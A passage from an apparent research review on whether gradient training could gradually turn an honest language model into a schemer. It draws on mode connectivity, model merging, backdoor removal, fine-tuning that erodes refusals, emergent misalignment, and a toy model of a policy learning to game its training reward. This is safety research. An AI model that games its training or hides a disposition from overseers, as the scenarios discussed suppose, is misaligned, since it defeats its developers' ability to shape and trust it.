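| CIFAR-100, ordinary, medium learning rate | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, connectivity-based | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Dominoes, ordinary, medium learning rate | 77.4% | 96.8% | 43.8% | 56.1% |
| Dominoes, connectivity-based | 72.0% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 9.9% |

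After ordinary fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 networks could classify photographs without a box, but they still relied on the box whenever there was one. The fine-tuning images had no boxes, so training on them didn't penalize this reliance. The two-weight model behaves the same way. Setting c to 0 removes the background and makes the loss (a − 1)². From the background solution (0, 1), gradient descent raises a to 1 and leaves b at 1, so the model learns to use the shape but keeps using the background.

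Connectivity-based fine-tuning removed nearly all of the network's reliance on the box in CIFAR-10. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, especially when 90% of the original images had cues, where the network still followed the cue on 46% of the images with a random photograph.

On CIFAR-10, the barrier term contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing it lowered accuracy with a random cue only from 73.4% to 69.3%, although the network then still relied on the box to some extent. The term mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where removing it lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%. Without the other added term, some Dominoes networks learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, which also creates a barrier but isn't the intended behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because, unlike the ordinary one, it uses labelled images with cues during fine-tuning.

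### A hidden behaviour that disappears along a path

Networks along a path can also lack a behaviour that the networks at both ends share. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, studied image classifiers with a *backdoor*. These classifiers worked normally on ordinary images but gave an attacker's chosen answer when a small pattern appeared in the image. In two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked at least 98% of the time.

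Zhao and colleagues trained a curve between the two networks on a small number of clean images. Along most of the curve, including the middle, the networks almost never gave the hidden response, and their ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of the two original networks. With 2,500 clean images, the network a tenth of the way along the curve had 88% accuracy and gave the hidden response 1.1% of the time.

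The loss is low along this curve because Zhao and colleagues measured it on clean images, where responding to the attacker's pattern does not lower the loss. A tenth of the original training images had contained the pattern and the attacker's label, and the networks in the middle of the curve no longer give that label. They would therefore have a much higher loss than the ends on the original training data. Because the barrier disappears only when the data change, the result doesn't clearly support the view that barriers rarely block a change of strategy.

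Zhao and colleagues found another case where the barrier depends on the choice of loss. They connected an ordinary network to one trained to resist *adversarial* images, which contain tiny changes meant to fool a classifier. Along the path, there was no barrier in the loss on ordinary images, but there was one in the loss on adversarial images.

Fine-tuning on clean images removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did on CIFAR-10, but it did worse on ResNets trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. After fine-tuning on 250 clean images, the backdoor still worked 63% of the time, compared with 4.3% for a network a fifth of the way along the curve. Both networks had 89% accuracy on ordinary images, so fine-tuning failed to find a network that was just as accurate and much less vulnerable.

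### A route with nothing to push training along it

Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues found low-loss curves between networks that use different strategies, so at least for these classifiers, a difference in strategy doesn't have to put a barrier on every path. We therefore can't conclude that an honest model could never become a schemer just because the two work differently.

The same experiments give little reason to expect training to follow these nearly flat paths. In several cases, training kept the network's old strategy when another was available. QQP models in the middle of a cluster stayed there, and networks given ordinary fine-tuning still used the box and often kept the backdoor.

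When training did change a network's strategy, something usually favoured the new one. Some QQP models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, which has a better ordinary score. Connectivity-based fine-tuning directly penalizes the old strategy. A large learning rate is a partial exception, since it seems to work by disrupting what the network has learned.

None of these experiments tested for a path from one strategy to the other along which the loss falls the whole way. Answering the incrementalism objection would require such a path.

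### Whether one basin means one algorithm

Samin's post questions the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that a network has one strategy at a time. It draws on research on grokking by Neel Nanda and others, who examined the internal circuits of a small network as it learned addition modulo a fixed number. The circuits for the general rule begin to form almost at the start of training, while memorization still determines nearly all the answers. This suggests that the network does not first memorize its training examples and only then move along the valley floor until it finds the general rule.

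According to Samin, the gradient points mostly towards better memorization and slightly towards the general rule, and the network builds circuits for both at once. When the general circuits are accurate enough, the network starts to rely on them, and its accuracy on new examples rises quickly. The visible shape of the loss landscape mainly reflects whichever algorithm affects the loss most at the time. Samin suggests that a misaligned algorithm could similarly grow inside a model whose outputs come almost entirely from a different algorithm, but is unsure whether the result carries over from such a small network to language models.

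One commenter objects that every point in a basin must implement exactly the same algorithm, including its internal steps. The network would then pass through dozens of basins as it adds and removes circuits, and never occupy two at once. This disagreement is mostly about how to define a basin. If basins are defined more loosely, by linear connectivity, a network can shift its reliance from one circuit to another without leaving its basin, as the two-weight model does.

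Another commenter cites Juneja and colleagues and Lubana and colleagues as evidence that models share a basin only if they generalize in similar ways. The reply is that both papers relate networks' strategies to whether a straight line connects them, but training can follow a curve, and Lubana and colleagues found low-loss curves between dissimilar networks. That seems right, so the papers' results are compatible with Samin's claim.

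*How Good Is a Single Basin?* also suggests that a basin contains more than one useful solution. Averaging the predictions of several networks works better when they come from different basins, but networks within one basin recovered much of this advantage when they were trained to imitate networks from others. The paper conjectures that any basin already contains at least part of the knowledge found in other basins, but that training can't easily find it without learning from networks in those basins. The evidence is the accuracy of combined predictions, so the networks may not differ in strategy as the MNLI clusters do.

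Samin's account depends on the gradient strengthening the second algorithm somewhat while that algorithm is still incomplete. This apparently happens in modular addition, but the incrementalism objection gives reason to doubt that it would happen with an incomplete mechanism for scheming.

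## Behaviour along paths between fine-tuned language models

A model that became a schemer late in training would already be a capable language model, with most of its weights settled by pretraining. The closest experiments to this case use language models that started from the same pretrained model and then learned to behave differently. Researchers often test points on the straight line between the weights of two such models because they want to combine them, which is called *model merging*. They have measured behaviour as well as loss along these lines.

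### Why fine-tuned models lie close together

Separately pretrained transformers need their hidden units matched before the straight line between their weights has low loss, but copies fine-tuned from one model usually don't. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and that each hidden unit keeps the role it acquired in pretraining, so the units of the two copies already line up.

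They also give a worst-case version of the midpoint estimate that Singh and colleagues use for copied networks. If the loss's curvature has magnitude at most K in every direction, the barrier at the midpoint is at most K/8 times the squared distance between the two models.

*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) tested how much a shared starting point matters, using the small language model DistilGPT-2. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's weights. A second DistilGPT-2, trained from scratch on other text, had weights much further from the first model's, and every model on the line between the two failed at basic language tasks. When two models share a starting point, a mixture of their weights can outperform both, as *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found for two copies of the language model T5 fine-tuned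 on MNLI.

Some fine-tuned models are much further apart than others. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between two models' weights as a percentage of the norm of one model's weights. The distance was 0.55% and 0.64% for two pairs that others had merged successfully. It was 7.9% between a version of Qwen3-4B that answers directly and one that first reasons at length, and 3.8% for the larger Qwen3-30B pair. Two unrelated models with weights of equal norm would be about 141% apart.

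The Qwen3-4B pair is still close by that standard, but it is 14 times as far apart as the closest merged pair. If both pairs have the same curvature and equally large weights, the bound is about 200 times weaker for the Qwen3-4B pair. Lan and colleagues attribute the distance to a change of strategy, which they think requires adjustments throughout the network. Longer training after the two versions separated could also explain it.

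### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* measures how far a single model can move before its abilities fail. The test adds random noise to all the weights at once:

θ(α) = θ + αδ

where each entry of δ comes from a standard normal distribution, so a typical weight changes by about α. At each noise level, the model takes tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. Every answer counts as either right or wrong.

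The scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size hardly change up to a certain noise level and then collapse. Different random directions give nearly identical curves. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test gives 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score intact at α = 0.01. That change is large compared with one of the successful merges Lan and colleagues discuss, in which the vast majority of weights differed by less than 0.002.

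The stable region grows with model size. The performance of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters declines smoothly as the noise increases, while that of larger models stays flat up to a certain noise level and then drops steeply.

Part of this shape comes from marking answers right or wrong. The landscape stays smooth when measured by likelihood, because a model can assign less probability to an answer long before it gives a different one. Right-or-wrong marking may not explain the whole shape, though, because models inside the stable region often write quite different solutions and still reach the correct answer.

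The landscape is very different in the direction that damages performance fastest, where all the tested abilities disappear at even the smallest distance tried. The paper uses gradient-based search to find this direction and keeps it the same length as the random directions.

Both results can hold at once because a random direction is spread over billions of dimensions. Suppose the loss has curvature h in k of the d dimensions and is flat in the others. Random noise of size α in each dimension lies mostly in the flat dimensions and raises the loss by about ½α²hk. A step of the same total length taken entirely within the curved dimensions raises it by ½α²hd. With a thousand curved dimensions out of seven billion, the second rise is seven million times the first.

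Tolerance of random noise is therefore little evidence of what training can do, since gradient descent does not move in random directions. Fine-tuning directions fall between the two extremes. On the line from Qwen2.5-7B towards an official version fine-tuned on similar data, the scores behave much as they do under random noise. Towards a version trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the stable region is narrower and the scores change more sharply at its edges.

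The most relevant line leads to a version trained for only ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers. Along it, the refusal score collapses quickly, while most measures of ability, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming, stay flat. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such training moves along nearly worst-case directions, since the worst-case direction destroys every ability. But it fits an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples.

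### Barriers between specialists

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured barriers between models fine-tuned for different purposes. They trained five experts from each of three Qwen 3.5 models (0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters), one each for mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a correction, built from two much smaller matrices, to each weight matrix. They kept training each expert for up to five times as long as it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out examples.

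The average barrier on the straight line between two experts grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal amount of training. A loss increase of 0.35 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 30%. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA's small corrections keep the experts in the pretrained model's basin, but they couldn't test this because they trained no experts without LoRA. Heavier training of Qwen2.5-1.5B had raised the loss by about 7 on the line from its base model, so related models don't always have low barriers between them.

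Behaviour deteriorated more than these barriers might suggest. By the end of the longest training, an equal average of all five experts had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average refused 25.5% of harmful requests when made from experts trained for the optimal time, and 6.0% when made from experts trained five times as long. Merging the same overtrained experts with TIES, a method that discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts over the sign of the rest, gave a refusal rate of 64.0%.

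Averaging the five experts equally scales each one's weight changes to a fifth, so the safety expert's influence would weaken even if there were no barriers. The barriers were measured between pairs of models and the refusal rates on mixtures of all five, so the two measurements describe different points in weight space. Still, two mixtures of the same five models differed tenfold in how often they refused.

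### From direct answers to long reasoning

A change in strategy is easier to see between the direct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. The reasoning version writes out its thoughts, prints a marker that closes them, and then answers. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested points along the straight line between the two versions, where λ is the reasoning version's share of the mixture. It counted how many responses contained the marker, as a sign of explicit reasoning. The table also shows average accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. IFEval measures how often a response obeys explicit instructions.

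| λ | AIME responses with explicit reasoning | AIME accuracy | Tokens per AIME response | GPQA accuracy | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct) | 0.0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 41.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 48.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 61.3% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 66.2% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 66.2% | 86.9% |
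| 1 (reasoning) | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 65.8% | 86.6% |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Up to about λ = 0.4, accuracy on AIME and GPQA rises with almost no explicit reasoning. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the model goes from almost never reasoning explicitly to always doing so. Above 0.6, the responses mainly get longer. The same stages appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3-30B, where the switch to explicit reasoning came between 0.5 and 0.8. Lan and colleagues also report "phase changes", ranges in which small changes in the mixture substantially alter behaviour.

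Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mixed the same two versions of Qwen3-4B and describe the change as smooth and monotonic. Average accuracy on their five mathematics tests rises smoothly, from 78.4% at λ = 0 to 81.0% at 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5 and 89.9% at 0.7. But the way the model gets its answers changes abruptly, with explicit reasoning in 0% of responses at λ = 0 and 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

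The switch also happens at different values of λ for different questions. At λ = 0.5, the mixture reasoned explicitly in 83% of its responses to school-level problems but only 50% of its responses to AIME 2024 problems. For another pair, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 71% and 0%. Some of this gap may arise because long responses reach the length limit before the closing marker. Even so, testing such a mixture only on easy problems would give the wrong idea of how it handles hard ones.

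Wu and colleagues then mixed only some of the model's 36 layers, at λ = 0.8, and kept the rest from the direct version. Mixing the middle third of the layers produced explicit reasoning in 11% of responses, mixing the last third produced it in 31%, and mixing both thirds produced it in every response. The combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if each took the model part of the way to a threshold.

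The evidence that loss stays low on this line is mostly indirect. Lan and colleagues infer a connected low-loss basin from benchmark scores that never collapse. Yang and colleagues infer linear connectivity from the cosine similarity of the weights, which is above 0.99 in every layer. Similar weights make a barrier less likely, but ruling one out requires measuring the loss along the line.

*Thinking at the Right Size* measured the loss along lines from the base model to its further-trained versions. Two of these lines meet at the base model and form a bent path from the direct version to the reasoning version, with no sharp barrier in the loss on general text. The base model has had neither kind of further training, so loss on general text can stay low along a path that removes one way of answering before adding another.

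The connected region also seems to be narrow in other directions. Lan and colleagues took the weight differences between the versions, dropped a random half of them and doubled the rest, and the resulting model lost nearly all ability to use language. If they applied these changes to the direct version, each weight would either keep its direct value or pass its reasoning value by the original difference between the two. The resulting model would then be exactly as far from the reasoning version as the direct version is, even though the direct version still works.

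### Sudden behaviour from gradual scores

A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and one leads the other by a gap g, its probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

This gives 1.8% at g = −4, 50% at g = 0 and 98.2% at g = 4. A rise in g from −12 to −4 would barely change the model's responses, while an equal rise from −4 to 4 would change nearly all of them.

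The stages in the Qwen3-4B mixtures fit this pattern. Explicit reasoning appears in 1.4% of responses at λ = 0.4 and 59.6% at λ = 0.5, which correspond to gaps of about −4.3 and 0.4. If the gap rose linearly through those values, explicit reasoning would appear in about one response in a million at λ = 0.2 and in 99.3% at λ = 0.6. Wu and colleagues measured 0.0% and 100.0%. This crude calculation treats reasoning as a single choice and all questions as alike, but it shows that a steady change in the scores would be enough to produce the switch.

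Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the change inside the model is gradual. They recorded the model's internal activations at the marker that opens its reasoning. The activations moved almost in proportion to λ along the direction in which they varied most, with a correlation of 0.974.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied jumps during training instead of along a line in weight space. They fine-tuned five language models on ten sentences whose correct next word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". During training, they measured how strongly each model favoured the correct word, taking into account how similar the two words' representations are. On several sentences, most of the change in this measure came in a single gradient step.

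The jumps also occurred with LoRA, which left the word representations unchanged, so they did not require a sudden reorganization of those representations. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the discontinuity lies entirely in the softmax. In their account, while both words are still unlikely, the gap grows slowly, at a rate proportional to 1 − G, where G is the overlap between the two words' representations. With an overlap of 0.85, as for "longing" and "yearning", it grows about 4.7 times more slowly than with an overlap of 0.30. The probabilities change little until the gap reaches the steep part of the softmax curve.

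This explains how a long build-up can end abruptly, but "entirely" is too strong. In the formula above, the probability never changes by more than a quarter of the change in the gap. A jump from 10% to 90% requires the gap to grow by 4.4, and if that happens in a single step, the scores have changed quickly too. Fixed word representations rule out one cause of such a change, but LoRA still changes the layers that compute the scores.

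The same experiments produced the opposite mismatch, in which the loss fell steadily but the correct word never became more likely than its rival. For example, if training raises the probability of the correct word from 1% to 40% and that of the rival from 5% to 45%, the loss drops from 4.6 to 0.9, but a model that always picks the most likely word still answers with the rival.

Enlarging a change that training has already made can also cause a behaviour to emerge. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) scaled up the weight change that reinforcement learning had produced in Qwen3-8B, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The scaled-up models began to print the marker that closes a block of reasoning, about where it appears in reasoning mode. Their accuracy rose towards that of reasoning mode but not above it. This suggests that training had moved the model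 towards a strategy it already had.

### Traits and emergent misalignment

Some behaviours change gradually rather than at a threshold. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) interpolated between pairs of models fine-tuned for different writing styles. The style score rose smoothly along the line, and perplexity never exceeded that of the worse endpoint. Formality is a matter of degree, unlike the presence of a block of explicit reasoning in a response.

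Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do. They froze 18 language models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the model's activations regardless of the input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. Such vectors could also make a model answer in a particular language or persona. If dispositions work similarly, training may only need to select one that is already available. But none of the behaviours they tested involved long-term goals.

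They also report that independently trained states are connected. They trained vectors for the same behaviour with different random seeds and tested five points on the straight line between two of them. Across nine behaviours, the worst point on the line kept a median of 99% of the improvement. But both ends of each line produce the same behaviour, so the result gives no evidence about paths between different dispositions. The lines also connect vectors added to the activations, while the model's weights stay fixed.

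Another measurement is more relevant to paths between behaviours. They could typically rotate a vector by 34 degrees and keep 90% of its effect. When they rotated a trait's vector towards another trait's, they kept 90% only up to 13 degrees and half up to 26. A behaviour therefore fades sooner when its vector is rotated towards that of a different behaviour. These angles don't show when the other trait appears, or whether the model has neither trait in between.

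Behaviours appeared somewhat abruptly even along the path from the original model. A vector typically produced half of its effect at 61% of its trained length and nine tenths at 80%.

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. This is closer to the change that matters for schemers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. Every model gave eight responses to each of 168 prompts outside its subject. The share of misaligned responses was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model.

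The paper also compared the probabilities that each model gave to fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned. Fine-tuning shifted each model's preference towards the misaligned answer in 49 or 50 of the 50 pairs. The pairs came from the medical model's responses, but the finance and sport models shifted by about as much. Despite these shifts, about seven in ten responses were still not misaligned.

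These figures describe finished models, so they don't show whether the change happened suddenly during training. They also don't show whether a model that first learned to misbehave in only one subject would begin to misbehave generally once nothing in training prevented it. If it did, there would be a path of decreasing loss from one disposition to the other.

### Behaviour that the loss hardly registers

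Loss is an average over examples, so a complete change of behaviour on rare prompts can barely affect it. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 99% to 1% on one prompt in ten thousand. The loss on that prompt rises from 0.01 to 4.6, but the average rises by less than 0.0005, far below any barrier that researchers would report. If the test data contain no such prompts, the measured loss doesn't change at all. An honest model and a schemer that behaves well throughout training would differ mainly on prompts of this kind.

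Low loss along a line therefore limits how much a model's behaviour can change on common test inputs, but it doesn't show where on the line other behaviour changes, or how quickly. A sudden change in behaviour also doesn't imply a barrier. While the desired response is still very unlikely, the supervised loss on it, −ln p, falls by almost one unit for every unit that the score gap rises, so gradient descent can move the model steadily towards a behaviour long before it appears in the model's outputs.

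This weakens one version of the incrementalism objection, that a disposition that appears all at once must require a jump in the weights. In Wu and colleagues' mixtures, AIME accuracy rose at every point tested from λ = 0 to 0.8, including points where explicit reasoning was still absent. That is closer than the classifier experiments come to a path between strategies on which every step helps. But Wu and colleagues needed the finished reasoning model to construct the path, and the IFEval score fell by nearly 15 points over the first half of it, so training that rewarded following instructions would have worked against the same steps. Extended reasoning is also obviously useful in a mathematics competition, while it is much less clear what a partly formed motive for scheming would improve before it was strong enough to affect the model's behaviour.

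## From supervised loss to reward that depends on the model's own behaviour

Nearly all the experiments so far measured supervised loss, but the no-barrier argument works only if the results also hold in *reinforcement learning*, where a model tries different behaviours and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

### The policy gradient

In supervised learning, the inputs and the correct outputs stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the network is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. Its actions affect which situations come next, so it generates its own training data. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only when the answer is complete.

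Write τ for one complete attempt, R(τ) for the total reward it earns, and p_θ(τ) for its probability under a policy with parameters θ. The return is the average reward over all possible attempts:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ changes only the probabilities. Since ∇p = p·∇ln p, the gradient is also an average over attempts:

∇J(θ) = average over τ of { R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) }

Here π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives, in situation sₜ, to the action aₜ it took at step t. The policy acts, and the update then makes the actions in each attempt more likely in proportion to the reward that attempt received. Subtracting the average reward from R(τ) doesn't change the gradient, and it makes attempts with below-average reward less likely.

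In practice, training estimates this average from a limited number of attempts. An attempt that the policy doesn't make contributes nothing to the estimate, however high its reward would have been. Supervised training can pull a network towards an answer it would almost never give, because the answer is in the data. The policy gradient can do this only once the policy has produced the answer.

If every sampled attempt earns the same reward, subtracting the average reward makes the gradient estimate zero. This is common when reward is sparse. If a task gives reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, and the policy chooses randomly between two options each time, about one attempt in a million succeeds.

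Noisy gradient estimates can make training difficult, but so can the shape of the return. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports experiments in a small grid world where training did poorly for this second reason, even with the exact gradient. Making the policy more random led to better solutions.

### Connected sets of good policies

*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) contains the closest counterpart to the connectivity theorems for supervised loss. A *superlevel set* contains every policy whose return is at least some value λ. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, every such set is connected, so a path joins any two policies without the return falling below that of the worse one.

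The proof starts with a policy that is simply a table of action probabilities for every situation. Averaging two such tables can give a poor policy, because the originals may spend their time in different situations. Zeng and colleagues instead weight each policy by how often it is in a situation. If μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) are the shares of time that policies 1 and 2 spend in situation s, the mixed policy is

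π_α(a | s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)]

Suppose policy 1 spends 90% of its time in some situation and always turns left there, while policy 2 spends 10% of its time there and always turns right. With α = ½, the mixed policy turns left 90% of the time in that situation.

The long-run average reward depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The formula mixes these frequencies, so the average reward changes linearly from one policy's value to the other's. If policy 2 is better than policy 1, every step along the path from 1 to 2 increases the average reward. In this idealized setting, the gradual route that Carlsmith's incrementalism objection requires always exists.

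However, the conditions are far from those of language models. There must be finitely many situations and actions, and every situation must keep recurring whatever the policy does. For a neural network, the first hidden layer also needs at least twice as many units as there are situations, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. If each text a language model might continue counts as a situation, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 situations from ten-token texts alone. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are impractical when there are many situations.

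The condition that every situation recurs also fits scheming poorly, because a schemer would differ from an honest model mainly in situations that never arise in training. The theorem also doesn't cover policies that observe only part of their situation, such as a model that can't tell whether it is in training. Zeng and colleagues cite a standard control problem in which the corresponding sets are connected if the controller observes everything but not if it observes only part, and they leave open whether the same happens in their setting.

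Even where the theorem applies, connected superlevel sets don't guarantee that gradient ascent succeeds. Zeng and colleagues give a volcano-shaped function as an example, much like the ring function turned upside down. Its superlevel sets are all connected, yet exact gradient ascent that starts at the bottom of the crater never moves.

### Straight lines between policies

Experiments on the return mostly use simulated robots. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) first measured how much a single update can change the return. They applied 1,000 alternative updates to each of 600 policies from three widely used training algorithms. For some policies, up to about 10% of the updates cut the usual return by at least half. In these failures, a simulated walker would keep almost the same gait as before and then suddenly trip.

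They then drew straight lines between policies trained with one of the algorithms, TD3. For each robot, they took 500 pairs of policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs, and tested 100 points on each line. They counted a point as a collapse if its return was less than a tenth of the worse endpoint's return. Collapses were rare on lines within a run, even though some of the paired policies were more than 100,000 updates apart. Lines between runs often crossed large valleys of low return.

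As with supervised networks, the regions of low return between runs may exist partly because the hidden units are ordered differently in each run, and curved paths might avoid them. Rahn and colleagues conjecture that each run specializes in one kind of behaviour. They leave open whether regions of low return separate policies that behave very differently, which is the question that matters for schemers.

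Some of the lines Rahn and colleagues studied led from a fragile policy to a sturdier one with a similar return, though ordinary training didn't necessarily follow them. To make a policy sturdier without already knowing a sturdier one to move towards, they tested each proposed update and rejected it if it made the worst outcomes too much worse. Over 40 gradient steps, this reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary training did.

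Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a line of good policies deliberately. They trained both ends together:

1. Pick random points on the line between the two ends and let those policies act.
2. Update both ends to raise the return of the policies on the line.
3. Add a penalty if the weights of the two ends point in similar directions, so that the line doesn't shrink to a single policy.

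The policies on the finished line all earned high reward in training but behaved differently from one another. A classifier given only their movements identified which of five policies had produced them 82% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences also mattered in new conditions. On 16 altered versions of a running robot, picking the best policy on the line after a short trial gave an average reward of 10,589, compared with 7,697 for a single policy trained in the usual way.

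This is direct evidence that return can stay high along a straight line while behaviour changes. But Gaya and colleagues trained the line to have this property, so it doesn't show that separately trained policies are connected or that ordinary training would move between them.

For some control problems, the return can be so jagged that it has no gradient to follow, as Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. Random actions help because they average the return over nearby behaviour, which smooths the landscape and can remove barriers. However, *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that this averaging can also erase the region from which training would reach the best policy, if that region is very small.

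### Mixing models trained on different rewards

Language models that start from the same weights can often be combined even after reinforcement learning has rewarded them for different things. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model that could already follow instructions. One copy, for example, was rewarded for writing complete summaries and another for writing factually accurate ones, as rated by two different reward models. The researchers trained both copies with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, using LoRA to learn small corrections to the weights, and then tested mixtures of the two models' weights.

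Because there are two rewards, they require each to pass the test separately. For both k = 1 and k = 2, the mixture must satisfy

R_k((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)R_k(θ₁) + λR_k(θ₂)

This means neither reward has a barrier, by the interpolated definition, on the line between the models. They report that the condition held for summaries, answers to technical questions, film reviews and helpfulness as an assistant. It also held for image captions and for a simulated humanoid, where one reward was for speed alone and the other also penalized forceful movements.

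The table compares the mixtures with models trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards. It shows how far each set of models falls short of an ideal point, measured as an area, so lower is better.

| Task | Mixing the weights | Training on mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Mixing two finished models is thus about as good as training a new model for every compromise between the two rewards. But this depends on the models sharing a starting point, since Rame and colleagues say that such linear connections fail when models are trained from scratch. For most of the language tasks, both reward models also judged whether the answer was adequate, so the two finished models probably behaved fairly similarly.

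For captions, each reward fell steadily along the line from the model trained on it to the other model. Gradient ascent on the first reward would therefore move back towards the first model, even though there is no barrier. In a small exception, Rame and colleagues took an image generator trained on one judge of picture quality and mixed in 10% or 20% of a model trained on a second judge, and the first judge's score rose too.

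Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, interpolated between models with more opposed aims. They fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained traffic model to favour both cars that cause dangerous encounters and realistic driving, but in opposite proportions. Mixing the two copies' weights produced behaviour ranging from natural to aggressive. The training used ranked pairs of trajectories instead of a policy gradient. The result suggests that behaviour can change along a straight line between the weights of related models, but it doesn't establish how reinforcement learning would get from one behaviour to the other.

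### A climb with no barrier that takes almost forever

A one-parameter model shows why the absence of a barrier is not enough. Suppose a model games its training with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

and earns a reward of 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. The return is then p, and its slope is p(1 − p). The slope is always positive, so exact gradient ascent always climbs. No barrier separates a model that almost never games training from one that almost always does.

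If θ changes at a rate equal to the slope, the time it takes to get from a negative starting value θ₀ to 0, where the model games training half the time, is

e^(−θ₀) − e^(θ₀) − 2θ₀

The table compares this with supervised training on examples of the behaviour. The supervised loss is −ln p, so θ rises at a rate of 1 − p.

| Starting θ | How often the model games training | Time to reach θ = 0 on reward | Time on supervised loss |
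|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 in 22,027 | 22,046 | 11.0 |
| −7 | 1 in 1,098 | 1,111 | 8.0 |
| −5 | 1 in 149 | 158 | 6.0 |
| −2 | 1 in 8 | 11.3 | 2.9 |

A plateau in reward need not be a plateau in loss. Starting from θ = −10, the learner trained on reward spends nearly two-thirds of its training time reaching −9. The supervised loss is steep at −10, although both learners have the same parameter and endpoint.

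These times assume the exact gradient. A real learner has to sample the behaviour first, and at θ = −10 a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 4% chance of containing it. If the batch doesn't contain it, all the rewards are 0 and so is the estimated gradient.

A barrier is a different kind of obstacle. Suppose that gaming training has two parts, such as working out what earns reward and acting on it, and that the model does each independently with probability p. It earns 1 if it does both, and loses 0.1 if it does only one. The return is then

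p² − 0.2p(1 − p) = 1.2p² − 0.2p

This falls until p reaches 1/12, or about 8%, and then rises. The dip is less than 0.01 deep, but if p starts below 1/12, exact gradient ascent makes the behaviour rarer and never crosses the dip, although it would eventually cross the plateau. At θ = −2, p is about 12%, so a model starting there would already be past the dip. How often the model shows the behaviour at the start therefore matters for both the plateau and the dip.

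### The same plateau in language models

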